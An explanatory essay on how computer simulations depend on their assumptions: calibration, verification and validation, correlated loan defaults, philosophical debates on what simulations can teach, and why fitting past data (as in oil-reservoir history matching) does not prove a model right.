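# Computer simulations, the assumptions that drive them, and the observations that correct them

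## What goes into a computer simulation?

A computer simulation is a program that works out, usually in many small steps, how a mathematical model behaves. Scientists first used simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. Today weather services run them to forecast storms, and banks run them to estimate how much they could lose on their loans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes two common types. Equation-based simulations use equations that govern the whole system, such as those for the motion of air. Agent-based simulations, more common in the social sciences, give each simulated person or firm its own rules of behaviour and have no equation for the whole system.

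The part of the world that a simulation describes is its target system: the atmosphere, say, or a bank's loans. The model is the set of assumptions about the target system, usually equations or rules, that the program works out. If those assumptions are wrong, the program will still work out their consequences, to as many decimal places as anyone wants, and the output need not look odd. (Philosophers dispute whether a simulation can nonetheless teach its builders something they did not assume.)

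### Dropping a ball

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study of how scientists and engineers check their simulations, gives a simple example. Experimenters want to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but their tower is only 60 metres high. They can time drops from lower heights, but they need a simulation to estimate the time from 100 metres.

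The simulation's builders first choose what to leave out, which here is air friction. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this kind of simplification "abstraction" and warns that any abstraction assumes the omission does not much affect the intended use. That assumption is safe for a bowling ball at these speeds.

Then they need an equation. With no air, the ball speeds up at a constant rate g, and a fall from height h takes t = √(2h/g) seconds. The rate g is a parameter, a number in the model that must have a value before the program can run.

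Choosing that value is the third step. In this example, the experimenters are assumed to know only that g lies between 8 and 12 metres per second per second, so the 100-metre drop could take anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. They time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and look for the values of g that reproduce those times. Choosing parameter values so that the model reproduces past data is called calibration. NASA also lists the name "tuning". Because the timings have a typical error of a tenth of a second, calibration gives a narrow range for g rather than a single value.

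The fourth choice is the numerical method. This model has an exact solution, but most don't, so the program must divide continuous time into steps and move the system forward one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a program approximates the original equations rather than strictly solving them. The size of the steps affects the result. With g set to 9.8 and the ball's speed held fixed for half a second between updates, the 100-metre drop takes 4.77 seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it takes 4.52 seconds, which agrees with the formula. The extra quarter of a second comes entirely from the method, since both runs use the same equation and the same g.

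Modellers use verification to catch such errors, which means checking that the program computes what the model specifies. They check whether the code carries out the intended procedure and how close that procedure comes to the true solution of the equations. When there is no exact solution to compare with, they make the steps finer and see whether the output stops changing significantly.

The figure of 4.52 seconds is for an imaginary ball falling without air. To treat it as a prediction about a real ball, the experimenters need validation, which means checking that the model describes the target system well enough for a stated purpose. They drop the ball from 60 metres, a height they left out of the calibration, and compare the measured time with the predicted one. The two times agree well. This is an out-of-sample test, which compares a model's predictions with data that played no part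 in building or calibrating it.

Even so, the National Research Council committee wrote that the confidence one should have in the 100-metre prediction "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner". The error range around the prediction allows for imprecise timing and doubt about g, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. It would be wrong for a basketball, because air slows the ball more the faster it falls. The g that fits the 10-metre drop is too high for the 50-metre drop, so no single value fits both. A mistake in a model's form that no choice of parameter values can fix is called a structural error.

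In practice, a simulation's results also depend on approximations, coding tricks and hardware. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that verification and validation cannot be separated as neatly as their definitions suggest. Modellers sometimes choose an equation partly because it cancels an error introduced by the step-by-step method. The equation and the program then cannot be checked separately, because they work only as a pair. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected to the word "validation" in 1994, arguing that validity is a property of logical arguments and that the term encourages overconfidence. The word is still used, but it is less misleading when accompanied by the phrase "for a stated purpose", because a model can be accurate about one quantity and very inaccurate about another.

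### One hundred loans

Suppose a bank holds 100 loans. It estimates from past records that each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting (ceasing to pay) in the coming year. The bank can absorb nine defaults and wants to know the probability of ten or more.

A standard way to estimate a probability is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random trial many times and counts the outcomes. To estimate the chance that ten or more of 100 loans default, when each has a 5% chance of defaulting, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each loan and records a default if the number is below 0.05. It repeats this for 100,000 rounds, and the share of rounds with ten or more defaults is the estimate.

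Anyone who writes that program has made an assumption, perhaps without noticing. Drawing a fresh number for each loan makes the defaults independent: one borrower's failure carries no information about another's. Under independence there is an exact formula to check the program against:

P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k), with k running from 0 to 9

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k loans out of 100. The answer is 2.8%, and a run of 100,000 rounds will typically give a result within about 0.05 percentage points of it.

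Now suppose that the borrowers share an economy. Nine years in ten are good, with a 3% chance of default on each loan, and one year in ten is bad, with a 23% chance. The average chance of default is still 5% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%). To simulate this, the program randomly picks a good or bad year at the start of each round, using those odds. The chance of ten or more defaults is about 0.09% in a good year and 99.98% in a bad year, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.09% + 0.1 × 99.98%, or about 10%.

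| | Independent defaults | Good and bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given loan defaults | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of defaults | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that two given loans both default | 0.25% | 0.61% |
| Chance of ten or more defaults | 2.8% | 10% |
| Chance of twenty or more defaults | about 1 in 10 million | 8% |

Both programs would pass verification, and both match the 5% average that the bank took from its records. But a bank that ran only the first would expect ten or more defaults in about one year in 35, while the second gives one year in ten. For twenty or more defaults, the two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. More computing power would not remove the difference, because extra rounds of the first program only bring its estimate for ten or more defaults closer to 2.8%.

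Only data about real loans can show which assumption is right, and an ordinary year supplies very little. A year with exactly three defaults has a probability of 14% under independence and 20% under the alternative, so seeing one barely favours either. A year with twenty defaults would end the argument, though by then the bank has lost the money. (An assumption about how far home loans fail together was also central to the models behind mortgage securities before 2007.)

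The National Research Council gives a similar example about weapons. If a random 10% of the weapons a factory makes are duds, a large stockpile will contain about one dud in ten. If instead there is a 10% chance that the science behind the design is wrong, either every weapon works or none does. Each weapon has a 10% chance of failing in both cases, so reporting only that figure would hide the difference.

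The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, says that building a model is "not purely a technical exercise" because the developer's judgment shapes the model's inputs, assumptions and method. It describes out-of-sample testing as one way to test a model during development, and comparing outputs with real-world outcomes as part of validation.

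### The map and the territory

People who work with simulations often quote Alfred Korzybski's remark that "A map is not the territory it represents". Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States and became an independent scholar, used it in a 1931 lecture to the American Mathematical Society and again in his 1933 book *Science and Sanity*. In the rest of the sentence, he added that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to that of the territory. Later writers mostly dropped this part, according to *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a 2026 essay on the history of the phrase.

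His example was a map of three cities. From west to east, their real order is Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. A map that shows them as Dresden, Paris, Warsaw includes all three cities but will still send a traveller the wrong way. The independent-loan program has the same flaw if the bank's borrowers share good and bad years. It has the right number of loans and the right chance of default for each, but it wrongly treats the defaults as unrelated.

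In *Escape from model-land* (2019), Erica Thompson of the London School of Economics and Leonard Smith of Oxford apply Korzybski's distinction between map and territory to simulations. They warn that something on the map may not exist in the territory and, worse, that a traveller may run into something the map does not show. They use "model-land" to mean the hypothetical world in which simulations are perfect. It is a comfortable place to work because every quantity has an exact definition, every statistical method is valid, and researchers can test one simulation against another without consulting an observation.

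Authors often give a simulated quantity the name of the real one, such as "household consumption" or "global average surface temperature", which makes it easy to confuse the two. Thompson and Smith doubt that the authors are confused, but they worry about readers who have decisions to make. They recommend distinguishing the real quantity, x, from the simulated one, x-model. Mountains in climate models, for example, can be kilometres shorter than the real mountains they are named after. In the loan example, the 2.8% chance of ten or more defaults applies to 100 imaginary loans that fail independently, though it sounds like a fact about the bank. The program contains no bad years, so a person could study its output for a long time without thinking of one.

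### How soon the world answers

The confusion does less harm when observations can correct it quickly. Thompson and Smith call a task weather-like if forecasters can compare predictions with outcomes often and soon. A weather model that issues a forecast every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts that can be checked against outcomes, so its users learn how far ahead and in which conditions to rely on it. Forecasting the closing value of an exchange rate or the price of Brent crude oil is also weather-like.

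In a climate-like task, people must make a decision before anyone can check the prediction. Sometimes there is only one forecast to make, as when physicists had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the Earth's atmosphere, or when economists had to judge how the euro would respond if Greece left it. In other cases the question recurs, but the system and the models have changed so much that the old record is a poor guide. Thompson and Smith count year-ahead forecasts of national output as climate-like, even though forecasters make new ones every year.

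The labels apply to tasks, and the same model can be used for both kinds. A weather service can run today's model a year ahead, but Thompson and Smith report that the resulting forecast contains less information than a list of past temperatures for that time of year.

The bank can check its model against a new count of defaults every year, much as forecasters can check theirs against the weather. But the two assumptions about its loans differ mainly in what they imply for bad years, which are rare. If bad years come one time in ten, and each year is independent of the last, a bank that tests the first program against ten years of new records has a 35% chance of seeing no bad year. It would then see about three defaults a year where the program predicted five, and might well conclude that its model was too cautious.

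## Can a simulation teach its builders something they did not assume?

The bank's first program could never produce a bad year, because nobody had written one into it. But scientists regularly report simulation results as discoveries, which suggests that simulations can do more than return what their builders put in. In 2007, the astronomer Steven Soter wrote that extensive simulations show how greatly the planets disturb small bodies on circular orbits at most locations in the solar system. Nobody had watched this happen. In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, the philosopher Beisbart (2012) quotes Soter's sentence and asks how anyone can learn about a system without observing it.

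### A simulation as an argument

He answers that a simulation is an argument, a chain of reasoning from premises to a conclusion. He adapted the idea from John Norton, who had proposed it for thought experiments such as Galileo's on falling bodies. His view consists of two theses. According to the reconstruction thesis, a simulation can be rewritten as an argument that supports the result exactly as well as the simulation does. According to the practice thesis, running the simulation carries out that argument.

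Beisbart's example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling on a thread. Something pushes it back and forth, and friction slows it down. The program keeps track of the angle of the thread, φ, and the speed at which the angle changes, V. At each step of length Δt it replaces both numbers:

new φ = φ + Δt × V

new V = V + Δt × (acceleration due to gravity, friction and the push)

The premises are these two rules and the starting values of φ and V, and the conclusion is the list of later values. With no friction and no push, the acceleration is −(g/l) sin φ, where l is the length of the thread. Suppose the thread is one metre long and the gum starts at rest at an angle of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. With steps of a tenth of a second, the first step leaves the angle at 0.2 and gives a speed of −0.195 radians per second. The second step reduces the angle to 0.181. A person could continue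 with pencil and paper, and Beisbart thinks that in principle nobody needs the computer. In practice, many of these arguments are far too long to work through by hand.

Computers also round numbers. A machine that adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰, so we can conclude only that the later angles are approximately those in the output.

On this view, the result of a simulation is a conditional statement that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Scientists can assert the conclusion only when they have good reason to accept the premises, and running the simulation doesn't provide that reason. Validation is meant to show that the premises describe the target system, but Beisbart leaves it outside his reconstruction.

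Many simulations have premises that nobody believes. Cosmologists simulate the growth of galaxies using particles that they know do not exist. Beisbart suggests reading such a simulation as an argument about an imaginary system, which then needs a second argument to connect that system to the real universe. Alternatively, the premise could be that matter is distributed as if it consisted of those particles.

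The practice thesis is harder to defend, since no one consciously reasons through the steps while the program runs. Beisbart relies on a proposal by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a person and a tool, such as a notebook of addresses, can together form one thinking system. The scientist and the computer would then work through the argument together. Beisbart admits that this may stretch the ordinary meaning of reasoning. But a reader who rejects this view can still accept the reconstruction thesis, which is enough to show that the result depends on the premises.

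People can still learn something new from an argument, because they do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The bank's second set of assumptions, with good and bad years, determined the chance of ten or more defaults, but few people who wrote down those assumptions could have given the figure without calculating it.

### Schelling's neighbours

A well-known example is the segregation model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agents are squares of two colours on a chessboard, and each has a preference for how many of its neighbours share its colour. Schelling found that mild preferences, as well as strong ones, led to fully segregated boards after several rounds.

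A row of eight households is enough to show how a simulation can teach its builders something they did not assume. Suppose that a household is content if at least one next-door neighbour is the same colour. At each turn, the leftmost discontented household moves to the nearest gap where it would be content, and the others close the space it left.

| | The row |
|---|---|
| Start | X O X O X O X O |
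| After one move | O X X O X O X O |
| After two moves | X X O O X O X O |
| After three moves | X X O O O X X O |
| After four moves | X X O O O O X X |

No household is content at the start, but after four moves all of them are, and the four O households live in one block, though none of them required that. Each would have accepted one neighbour of each colour, and the more mixed row X X O O X X O O would also have satisfied everybody. But every household that moves changes the surroundings of others, and the rule does not include that effect.

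The rules do not make segregation inevitable either. If agents fill a chessboard in alternating colours, and each moves only when fewer than a third of its neighbours share its colour, the board stays mixed. An agent in the interior has four matching neighbours out of eight, one on an edge has two out of five, and one in a corner has one out of three, so none of them moves. The starting arrangement is one of the assumptions, just as the starting angle is for the gum.

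These results are certain, and anyone can check them, but they concern rows and boards. For cities, the model shows that sharply divided neighbourhoods do not prove that the residents wanted sharp division. It cannot show that any particular city became divided in this way. Strong preferences produce the same pattern as mild ones, so nobody can tell from a map of a divided city which its residents had. Housing laws, rents and mortgage lenders' decisions could also divide a city, and the model includes none of them. To find out what happened, researchers would need evidence such as records of who moved and why.

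Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of explaining social patterns by "growing" them from simple rules, acknowledges that growing a pattern gives only one possible explanation of it (Lehtinen and Kuorikoski 2007, *Computing the Perfect Model*).

### Is a simulation an experiment?

Other philosophers have tried to solve the puzzle by arguing that simulations can teach us about the world because they are experiments. Stephen Norton (not the Norton of the thought experiments) and Frederick Suppe wrote in 2001 that "simulation modeling is just another form of experimentation". In their account, a simulation can detect real phenomena, much as an instrument does, if the right formal relations hold between the model, the physical system and the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these conditions are too strict, since nearly all simulations idealise and approximate more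 than the conditions allow.

An experimenter intervenes on something and observes how it reacts. Wendy Parker proposed in 2009 that in a simulation, the experimenter does this to the programmed computer. Her view draws attention to the real danger that a hardware fault can spoil a result. But that danger doesn't make a simulation an experiment, since a hardware fault can also corrupt a stored file, and we don't call opening a file an experiment. Beisbart (2017) objects in *Are computer simulations experiments?* that scientists may send a program to a network that assigns it to a machine at random. They never learn which machine ran it, so they can hardly have observed that machine. He prefers to think of the computer as an instrument.

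Margaret Morrison came closer to saying that scientists who run a simulation are experimenting on the target system itself. She argued that some simulation outputs count as measurements, and that much experimental work in particle physics already consists of adjusting parameters and comparing values after the data have come in. If physicists can learn about the world from that work, she reasoned, they can also learn about it from simulation. The comparison is fair for the calculations, but the physicists' calculations start from detector readings, and running a simulation adds no new readings.

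Beisbart makes a related point with the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which tested for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. The design of the apparatus left the answer open. Anyone simulating the experiment would have to write into the program, at least implicitly, whether the Earth moves through an ether, and the result would follow from that choice. A simulation therefore cannot refute its own assumptions. If a simulated universe looks nothing like the real one, cosmologists may well give up an assumption, but the evidence against it comes from their observations of the real universe.

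Simulations are sometimes a better guide than experiments, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a good simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. Such a simulation can use a theory of motion that astronomers have checked against observations for centuries.

The historian of economics Mary Morgan argued in 2005 that models and experiments can both surprise researchers, but only experiments can confound them by producing a result that their theory cannot explain. Economists who run experiments must therefore leave participants free to behave in ways that the theory does not predict.

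Emily Parke replied in 2014 that simulations often surprise their users, because researchers cannot foresee everything their assumptions imply and many work with models and code that other people wrote. She also thought it a mistake to distinguish two methods by what a researcher happens to know. Adrian Currie defended Morgan in 2017 by taking psychology out of the definition of surprise. For him, the surprise that matters is a form of real progress in knowledge that comes from bringing theory into contact with the world.

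The bank's loans show that both sides are partly right. Its staff might be surprised by how often independent defaults reach ten. If a former colleague had written the second program, they might also be surprised to find bad years in it. But a real year with twenty defaults would confound anyone who believed in independence. The first program can also produce twenty defaults if it runs long enough, but that result would not cast doubt on its assumption of independence.

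### News for whom?

Parke's remark about other people's code matters because someone who runs a model built by another person can learn things that the builder's assumptions contained. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, bases an account of simulation on this possibility.

She distinguishes knowledge that is only psychologically new to someone from knowledge that is "genuinely new". People who know their height, weight and the formula for body mass index may never have calculated their index. When they do, they learn nothing genuinely new in her sense, because what they already knew entailed the answer.

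In one of her examples, a meteorologist called Sam helps a city issue heat warnings. A national forecasting system predicts 41°C in two days, and Sam knows from its record that it almost always predicts the city's summer highs to within a few degrees. He did not build the system, lacks much of the specialist knowledge behind it, and has not seen the weather observations used in this forecast. If the forecast is reliable enough for him to know that it will be about 41°C, that knowledge is new to him.

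Parker compares this to a patient whose pathologist says a tumour is benign. The patient has not examined the tissue and could not interpret it, but the pathologist's word is evidence that there is medical evidence that the tumour is benign. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. Likewise, Sam's forecast is evidence that somebody has already collected observations that point to 41°C.

Parker's other example, based on a 2016 study by Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown, is an astrophysicist named Sarah who wants to explain an odd feature in the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Sarah builds her own model from Newtonian physics, adds an undiscovered planet, and finds that a planet with certain properties would produce the feature. The result may astonish her, but it is only psychologically new, because it follows from physics she already accepted. It is also conditional, like the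 results in the argument view. It gives her a reason to take the idea of another planet more seriously, but it is not an observation of one.

Parker's position is closer to Beisbart's than the word "new" suggests. She accepts that a simulation model provides no information about the world beyond what is implicit in its assumptions. Someone who had all of a scientific community's knowledge would learn nothing genuinely new from its simulations. But real scientists each have only part of that knowledge, and a large model can combine the work of specialists who could not reproduce one another's contributions.

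Her account works best for tasks like Sam's, which have a record of forecasts and outcomes. She concedes that scientists are often unsure how reliable their simulations are, and that they may gain new knowledge from them relatively rarely. She leaves open whether very simple models such as Schelling's provide evidence about the world.

### Equations and calculations in one package

*The Philosophy of Simulation* (Frigg and Reiss, 2009) argues that simulations raise few, if any, philosophical problems that older kinds of argument did not. Researchers have always studied one thing to learn about another. They give drugs to a small group of patients to find out what the drugs would do for everyone else, and they test model wings in wind tunnels. Frigg and Reiss separate two questions about simulations. The first, whether the computer has solved the equations accurately enough, is mathematical.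 The second, whether the equations describe the target system, also arises for models that people can solve on paper.

Winsberg replies that modellers often cannot check the equations separately from the numerical tricks used to solve them. In practice they test both together, by comparing the output with known facts. Frigg and Reiss accept that modellers work this way, but still want to treat the two as separate questions, because a bad equation and a bad calculation need different repairs. They concede that Winsberg has found a real difficulty, since modellers cannot tell which part is wrong when the output doesn't match the facts, and a match may result from two errors cancelling out.

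The falling ball shows how that can happen. Half-second steps made the 100-metre drop last a quarter of a second too long. If g is set to 11.0 instead of the correct 9.8, the same program gives 4.52 seconds, which is the right answer, because the error in g cancels the error from the coarse steps. The errors don't cancel for a 10-metre drop, where the program gives 1.61 seconds and the exact answer is 1.43.

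Frigg and Reiss regard this as a version of an old problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who observed that scientists can usually test hypotheses only in groups. But they agree that finding the problem within a single model is new, and that it makes extending a simulation to conditions without data riskier. It also complicates the argument view, because some of the premises may be steps that nobody thinks are true of the target system, and that modellers keep because the simulation as a whole has worked so far.

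### Trusting what nobody can follow

A sceptical reader can check each step of an ordinary argument. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the elements of it that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain this in terms of justification. An engineer who understands the hardware could account for every step of a program that prints a short greeting, but a large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could inspect in a lifetime.

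Julian Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering and says that well-designed programs avoid it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers hide low-level details from one another so that each can concentrate on one part.

Their solution, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it is reliable, even if no one can follow the steps. A reliable process is one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of support for a process's reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether a result survives changes to the model), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Sam's trust in his forecasting system fits this account well, because he knows how often it has been right even though he cannot follow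 its calculations.

In 2019 John Symons and Ramón Alvarado criticised the idea that people are entitled to trust simulations by default, as they trust their senses or what others tell them. They argued that competent makers and sound equations are not enough reason to trust a program, just as trusting mathematics is not enough reason to trust someone to do it well. In their view, trust in a program has to be based on how the program itself performs.

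Even a good performance may be hard to interpret. Symons and Jack Horner pointed out in 2014 that a typical scientific program can take more than 100 million different paths through its code, depending on the conditions it meets. No one can test them all, and because errors are not spread randomly among the paths, testing a sample reveals little about the rest. Alvarado adds that judging a device's reliability requires some knowledge of how it fails. These objections do not undermine Sam's reliance on summer forecasts for his city, which have a long record, but they weigh against trusting the program with a task it has never performed, such as forecasting a kind of heatwave missing from its record.

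### Why economists preferred a proof

Opacity is one reason economists have been wary of simulation. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski searched five of the discipline's most prestigious journals for papers with "simulation" in the title. They found 47 in one database and 112 in another, and a large share of those were about statistical methods. Many dated from the 1960s, and the number of papers showed no upward trend.

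Economists readily used computers to solve equations that were too hard to solve by hand, but they avoided agent-based simulation. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski give the example of a simulated stock market that Blake LeBaron, W. Brian Arthur and Richard Palmer described in 1999. Its traders tried out forecasting rules and dropped those that did badly. When the traders revised their rules slowly, the market came close to the equilibrium of standard theory, in which everyone's expectations are consistent with one another. Quicker revision produced several features of real markets that were hard to explain with the standard theory, such as long spells of large price swings.

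The authors could derive that equilibrium on paper only by assuming that all traders had the same attitude to risk. Economists knew such assumptions were unrealistic but accepted them because they made a proof possible. A proof has advantages over a simulation. It usually covers every value of the parameters, whereas each simulation run covers one set of values, and it lets readers see which assumption is responsible for the result. Simulation code is also long and tedious to check, and journals had no tradition of asking referees to check it.

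Lehtinen and Kuorikoski do not think these difficulties justify rejecting simulation. Researchers can rerun a program with other values to see which ones matter, and they can check code in principle. In their view, the rest of the resistance came from an idea of what it means to understand something. Economists tended to believe that they understood a result only if they could derive it themselves, and a computer does the deriving for them. (The same economists were happy to use statistical software whose workings they never inspected.)

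In Beisbart's terms, the simulated market and the standard theory are both arguments. A proof makes the steps easier to follow, but it doesn't make the premises true. To learn about a real stock market, an economist has to compare either one with real prices and traders.

The claim that a simulation contains only the modeller's map therefore holds, with two qualifications. The map may be the work of hundreds of people and include observations that its user has never seen, which is how Sam can learn tomorrow's weather from it. It may also contain unintended effects, such as those of a rounding error or a half-second step. When a result surprises its builders, they may have discovered a consequence of their assumptions or a fault in their program, and they cannot find out which by running the same code again.

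## Why does a good fit to the past not show that a model is right?

Modellers usually test a model's assumptions by comparing its output with the past. If the model reproduces ten years of records, that is some evidence in its favour, but the strength of that evidence depends on what happened in those years.

Suppose an economist wants to predict house prices. For ten years, household income and credit (the amount that households have borrowed) have both grown 2% a year, and house prices have grown 4% a year. Her model is:

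price growth = a × income growth + b × credit growth

To calibrate the model, she looks for values of a and b that turn 2% income growth and 2% credit growth into 4%. Every pair that adds up to 2 fits all ten years perfectly. Then credit falls by 5% while income still grows 2%.

| Values | Prediction for each past year | Prediction when credit falls |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | +4% | +4% |
| a = 1, b = 1 | +4% | −3% |
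| a = 0, b = 2 | +4% | −10% |

The predictions range from another good year to a crash, and the record does not support any one of them over the others. Ten more years in which credit and income grew at the same rate would not help, because they would only show again that a and b must add up to 2. A single year in which the two grew at different rates would be more useful. If credit had once grown 3% while income grew 2%, the three versions would have predicted price rises of 4%, 5% and 6%, and the actual figure would have supported one of them, provided that nothing else moved prices that year.

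The economist may not know she has a choice. If she believes income drives house prices, she will leave credit out, find that a = 2 fits perfectly, and feel the data have confirmed her belief.

A bad fit is more informative than a good one. If prices had grown 4% in some years and 9% in others while income and credit kept growing 2%, no values of a and b could have matched them. Thompson and Smith argue more generally that tests against the data used for calibration are weak evidence that a model is adequate, but can be strong evidence that it is inadequate.

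### An invented oil field

Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006), in *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, found the same problem with a model that, unlike the economist's crude one, was exactly right. Their example came from the oil industry, where engineers adjust a model of the underground rock until it reproduces the past output of the wells. The industry calls this history matching, and people often assume that a model calibrated this way can predict at least something.

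Nobody knows exactly what the rock in a real field is like, so *An analysis of history matching errors* (Tavassoli, Carter and King, 2005) uses an invented reservoir. It is simple, two-dimensional and layered, with a fault through it. Three parameters are unknown: how far the rock on one side of the fault has slipped, the permeability of the good layers (how easily fluid flows through them), and the permeability of the poor layers.

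According to Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong*, Jonathan Carter next gave the parameters arbitrary values and treated the resulting model as the field. He ran it to produce three years of data, which were perfect by definition. Then he discarded the values and used standard calibration methods to recover them from the data.

Carter expected calibrating the model to three years of data from the field to be a formality. But many different sets of values fitted those years, much as many pairs of numbers add up to 2, and they gave different predictions for later years. The calibrated model predicted the field's later behaviour very badly, even though neither the model's structure nor the measurements contained any errors. When Carter added tiny flaws to the model or the data, the predictions became far worse.

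*Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models* (Tabassum Tinni, 2020) suggests why some matches predict well and others don't. Oil companies often pump water into a reservoir to push the oil towards the wells, and eventually the water reaches the wells too. Tinni compared pairs of simulated reservoirs, treating one as real and the other as its model. If water had reached the wells in both during the matched period, the forecast was generally good. Some close matches still led to poor forecasts, and a moderately bad match sometimes led to a good one, depending on how far ahead the forecast went. A production record that ends before the water arrives can't show whether the model predicts what happens when it does.

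Forecasts are also harder when somebody is about to change the system, which is often why they want a forecast. Maschio (2016), in *Analysis of history matching and production forecast using a theoretical reservoir model*, took three groups of models that matched the history of an invented reservoir equally well, added a new well in the middle, and ran the models on to day 2,700. The range of one group's forecasts for total water production included the true value, but another group's forecasts were considerably wrong and the third's were completely wrong.

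History matching is still useful. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) accepts that a good match does not ensure a reliable forecast, but considers it reckless to forecast from a model without a reasonable match.

### Keeping every model that fits

The hydrologist Keith Beven, who modeled how rainfall becomes river flow, called this problem equifinality, meaning that many sets of parameter values, and sometimes quite different model structures, reproduce the observations about equally well. It occurs well outside hydrology and geology. *Uncertainty from Model Calibration*, a study of global transport energy use, found that one model could reproduce the historical data reasonably well under different calibrations.

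Beven responded by no longer looking for a single best set of values. Modellers can run the model with many sets, reject those that fit badly, and make forecasts with all the rest. If the house-price economist allows only values of a and b that are zero or more, she would then report that prices could change by anything from a 4% rise to a 10% fall. A lender would learn more from that range than from any single forecast within it.

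The modeller still has to decide what counts as a bad fit. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020) uses a standard measure called implausibility:

implausibility = |observed value − predicted value| / √(sum of the variances)

The variances (squared standard deviations) allow for measurement error, structural error in the model, and error from using a fast statistical approximation instead of the full simulation. Modellers usually discard a set of values if its implausibility exceeds 3, and call the remaining sets "not ruled out yet".

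Suppose a well produced 100 barrels a day and one version of the model gives 112. If the standard deviation is 3 barrels for measurement error and 4 for structural error, and the modellers use the full simulation, the implausibility is 12/√(9 + 16) = 2.4, and they keep the version. If they made no allowance for structural error, it would be 12/3 = 4, and they would reject it. Their judgment about how wrong their equations might be therefore helps decide which versions they keep.

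Matching a model to past data is becoming easier. *Subsurface Model Programming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, in a single pass and without tools, changed the rock properties in 54 of the 1,761 cells of a model called PUNQ-S3. The edited model matched 16.5 years of production history more closely on every field-wide measure. At one well, the typical error in the share of water in the output fell from 16.5 to 3.0 percentage points. The closer match does not show that the new rock properties in those 54 cells are correct, since changes to other cells might have matched the history just as well.

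A new experiment under different conditions is a harder test of a model than the observations it was fitted to. *Direct comparison of numerical simulations and experiments of CO2 injection and migration* (2023) describes models calibrated on one injection of carbon dioxide into a tank of layered sand. The researchers then applied the models to a much longer injection in the same tank, and to another tank with a different arrangement. They wanted to know whether calibration had improved the models' physics or only fitted them to one set of observations.

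Before simulating the longer injection, the researchers saw that the amount of gas collecting against a fault could be higher or lower than their old value of one parameter allowed, so they could not carry over the whole calibration. In one simulation, water containing carbon dioxide also reached the edge of the tank, which did not happen in the experiment. Other predictions agreed well with the observations.

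### Open systems

In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz gave a more general reason why a good match cannot prove a model right. They argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean "prove true", which is much more than checking a program.

Natural systems are open, unlike the closed systems of logic and mathematics, in which definitions and axioms settle everything that matters for a proof. The builders of a groundwater model, for example, have measured the rock only where someone drilled, and something they left out may affect the flow. A prediction may also succeed only because two errors cancel out, as with the falling ball. Even without such luck, it is a fallacy to infer that a model is correct because its prediction was, since other models may make the same prediction.

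Vanclay and Skovsgaard (1997), who studied models of forest growth, repeat the point that a model can be shown to be right only if the system is closed. Carter's oil field was closed, because he had declared the model true and nothing outside it could interfere. Even so, three years of perfect data did not identify the right parameter values. Engineers with a real field have the same difficulty, and they also have imperfect equations and noisy measurements.

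Oreskes and colleagues did not conclude that models are useless. Agreement with observations can give a model some support, and more when the observations are varied. *How Computational Models Predict* (2013) lists the main complaints of critics such as Oreskes and Beven, including poor track records and predictions that nobody can test because the conditions they assume do not occur. For example, a forecast of what happens if credit falls by 5% goes untested if credit falls by only 1%. These critics still generally recommend simulations for explaining past events and learning how a system works.

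### How recalibration absorbs failure

Suppose that credit does fall by 5%, income grows by 2%, and house prices fall by 17%. None of the economist's three versions predicted this. She recalibrates and finds that a = −1 and b = 3 fit all eleven years exactly, but the negative a implies that rising incomes lower house prices.

She could have found values of a and b to fit any price change that year. For a change of p%, they are b = (4 − p)/7 and a = 2 − b. The crash could therefore show that her old parameter values were wrong, but it could not be evidence against the form of her equation. If she recalibrates after each failure without asking whether the new values make sense, she may never question the equation.

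Dropping a basketball from a tower, where no single value of g fits every height, shows the same thing happening gradually. Suppose that air resistance stops the ball from falling faster than 20 metres per second. The modeller uses the formula for a fall without air, starts with g = 9.8, and changes g after each drop to match the latest time. (The actual times below come from a standard formula for air resistance.)

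| Height | Predicted time | Actual time | g after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.43 s | 1.49 s | 9.0 |
| 30 m | 2.58 s | 2.79 s | 7.7 |
| 50 m | 3.60 s | 3.87 s | 6.7 |
| 100 m | 5.47 s | 6.41 s | 4.9 |

After every drop the model matches the latest measurement exactly, but every new prediction is too short. The last column shows that something is wrong, because g falls by half although gravity has not changed. A modeller who kept only the current value of g would miss this.

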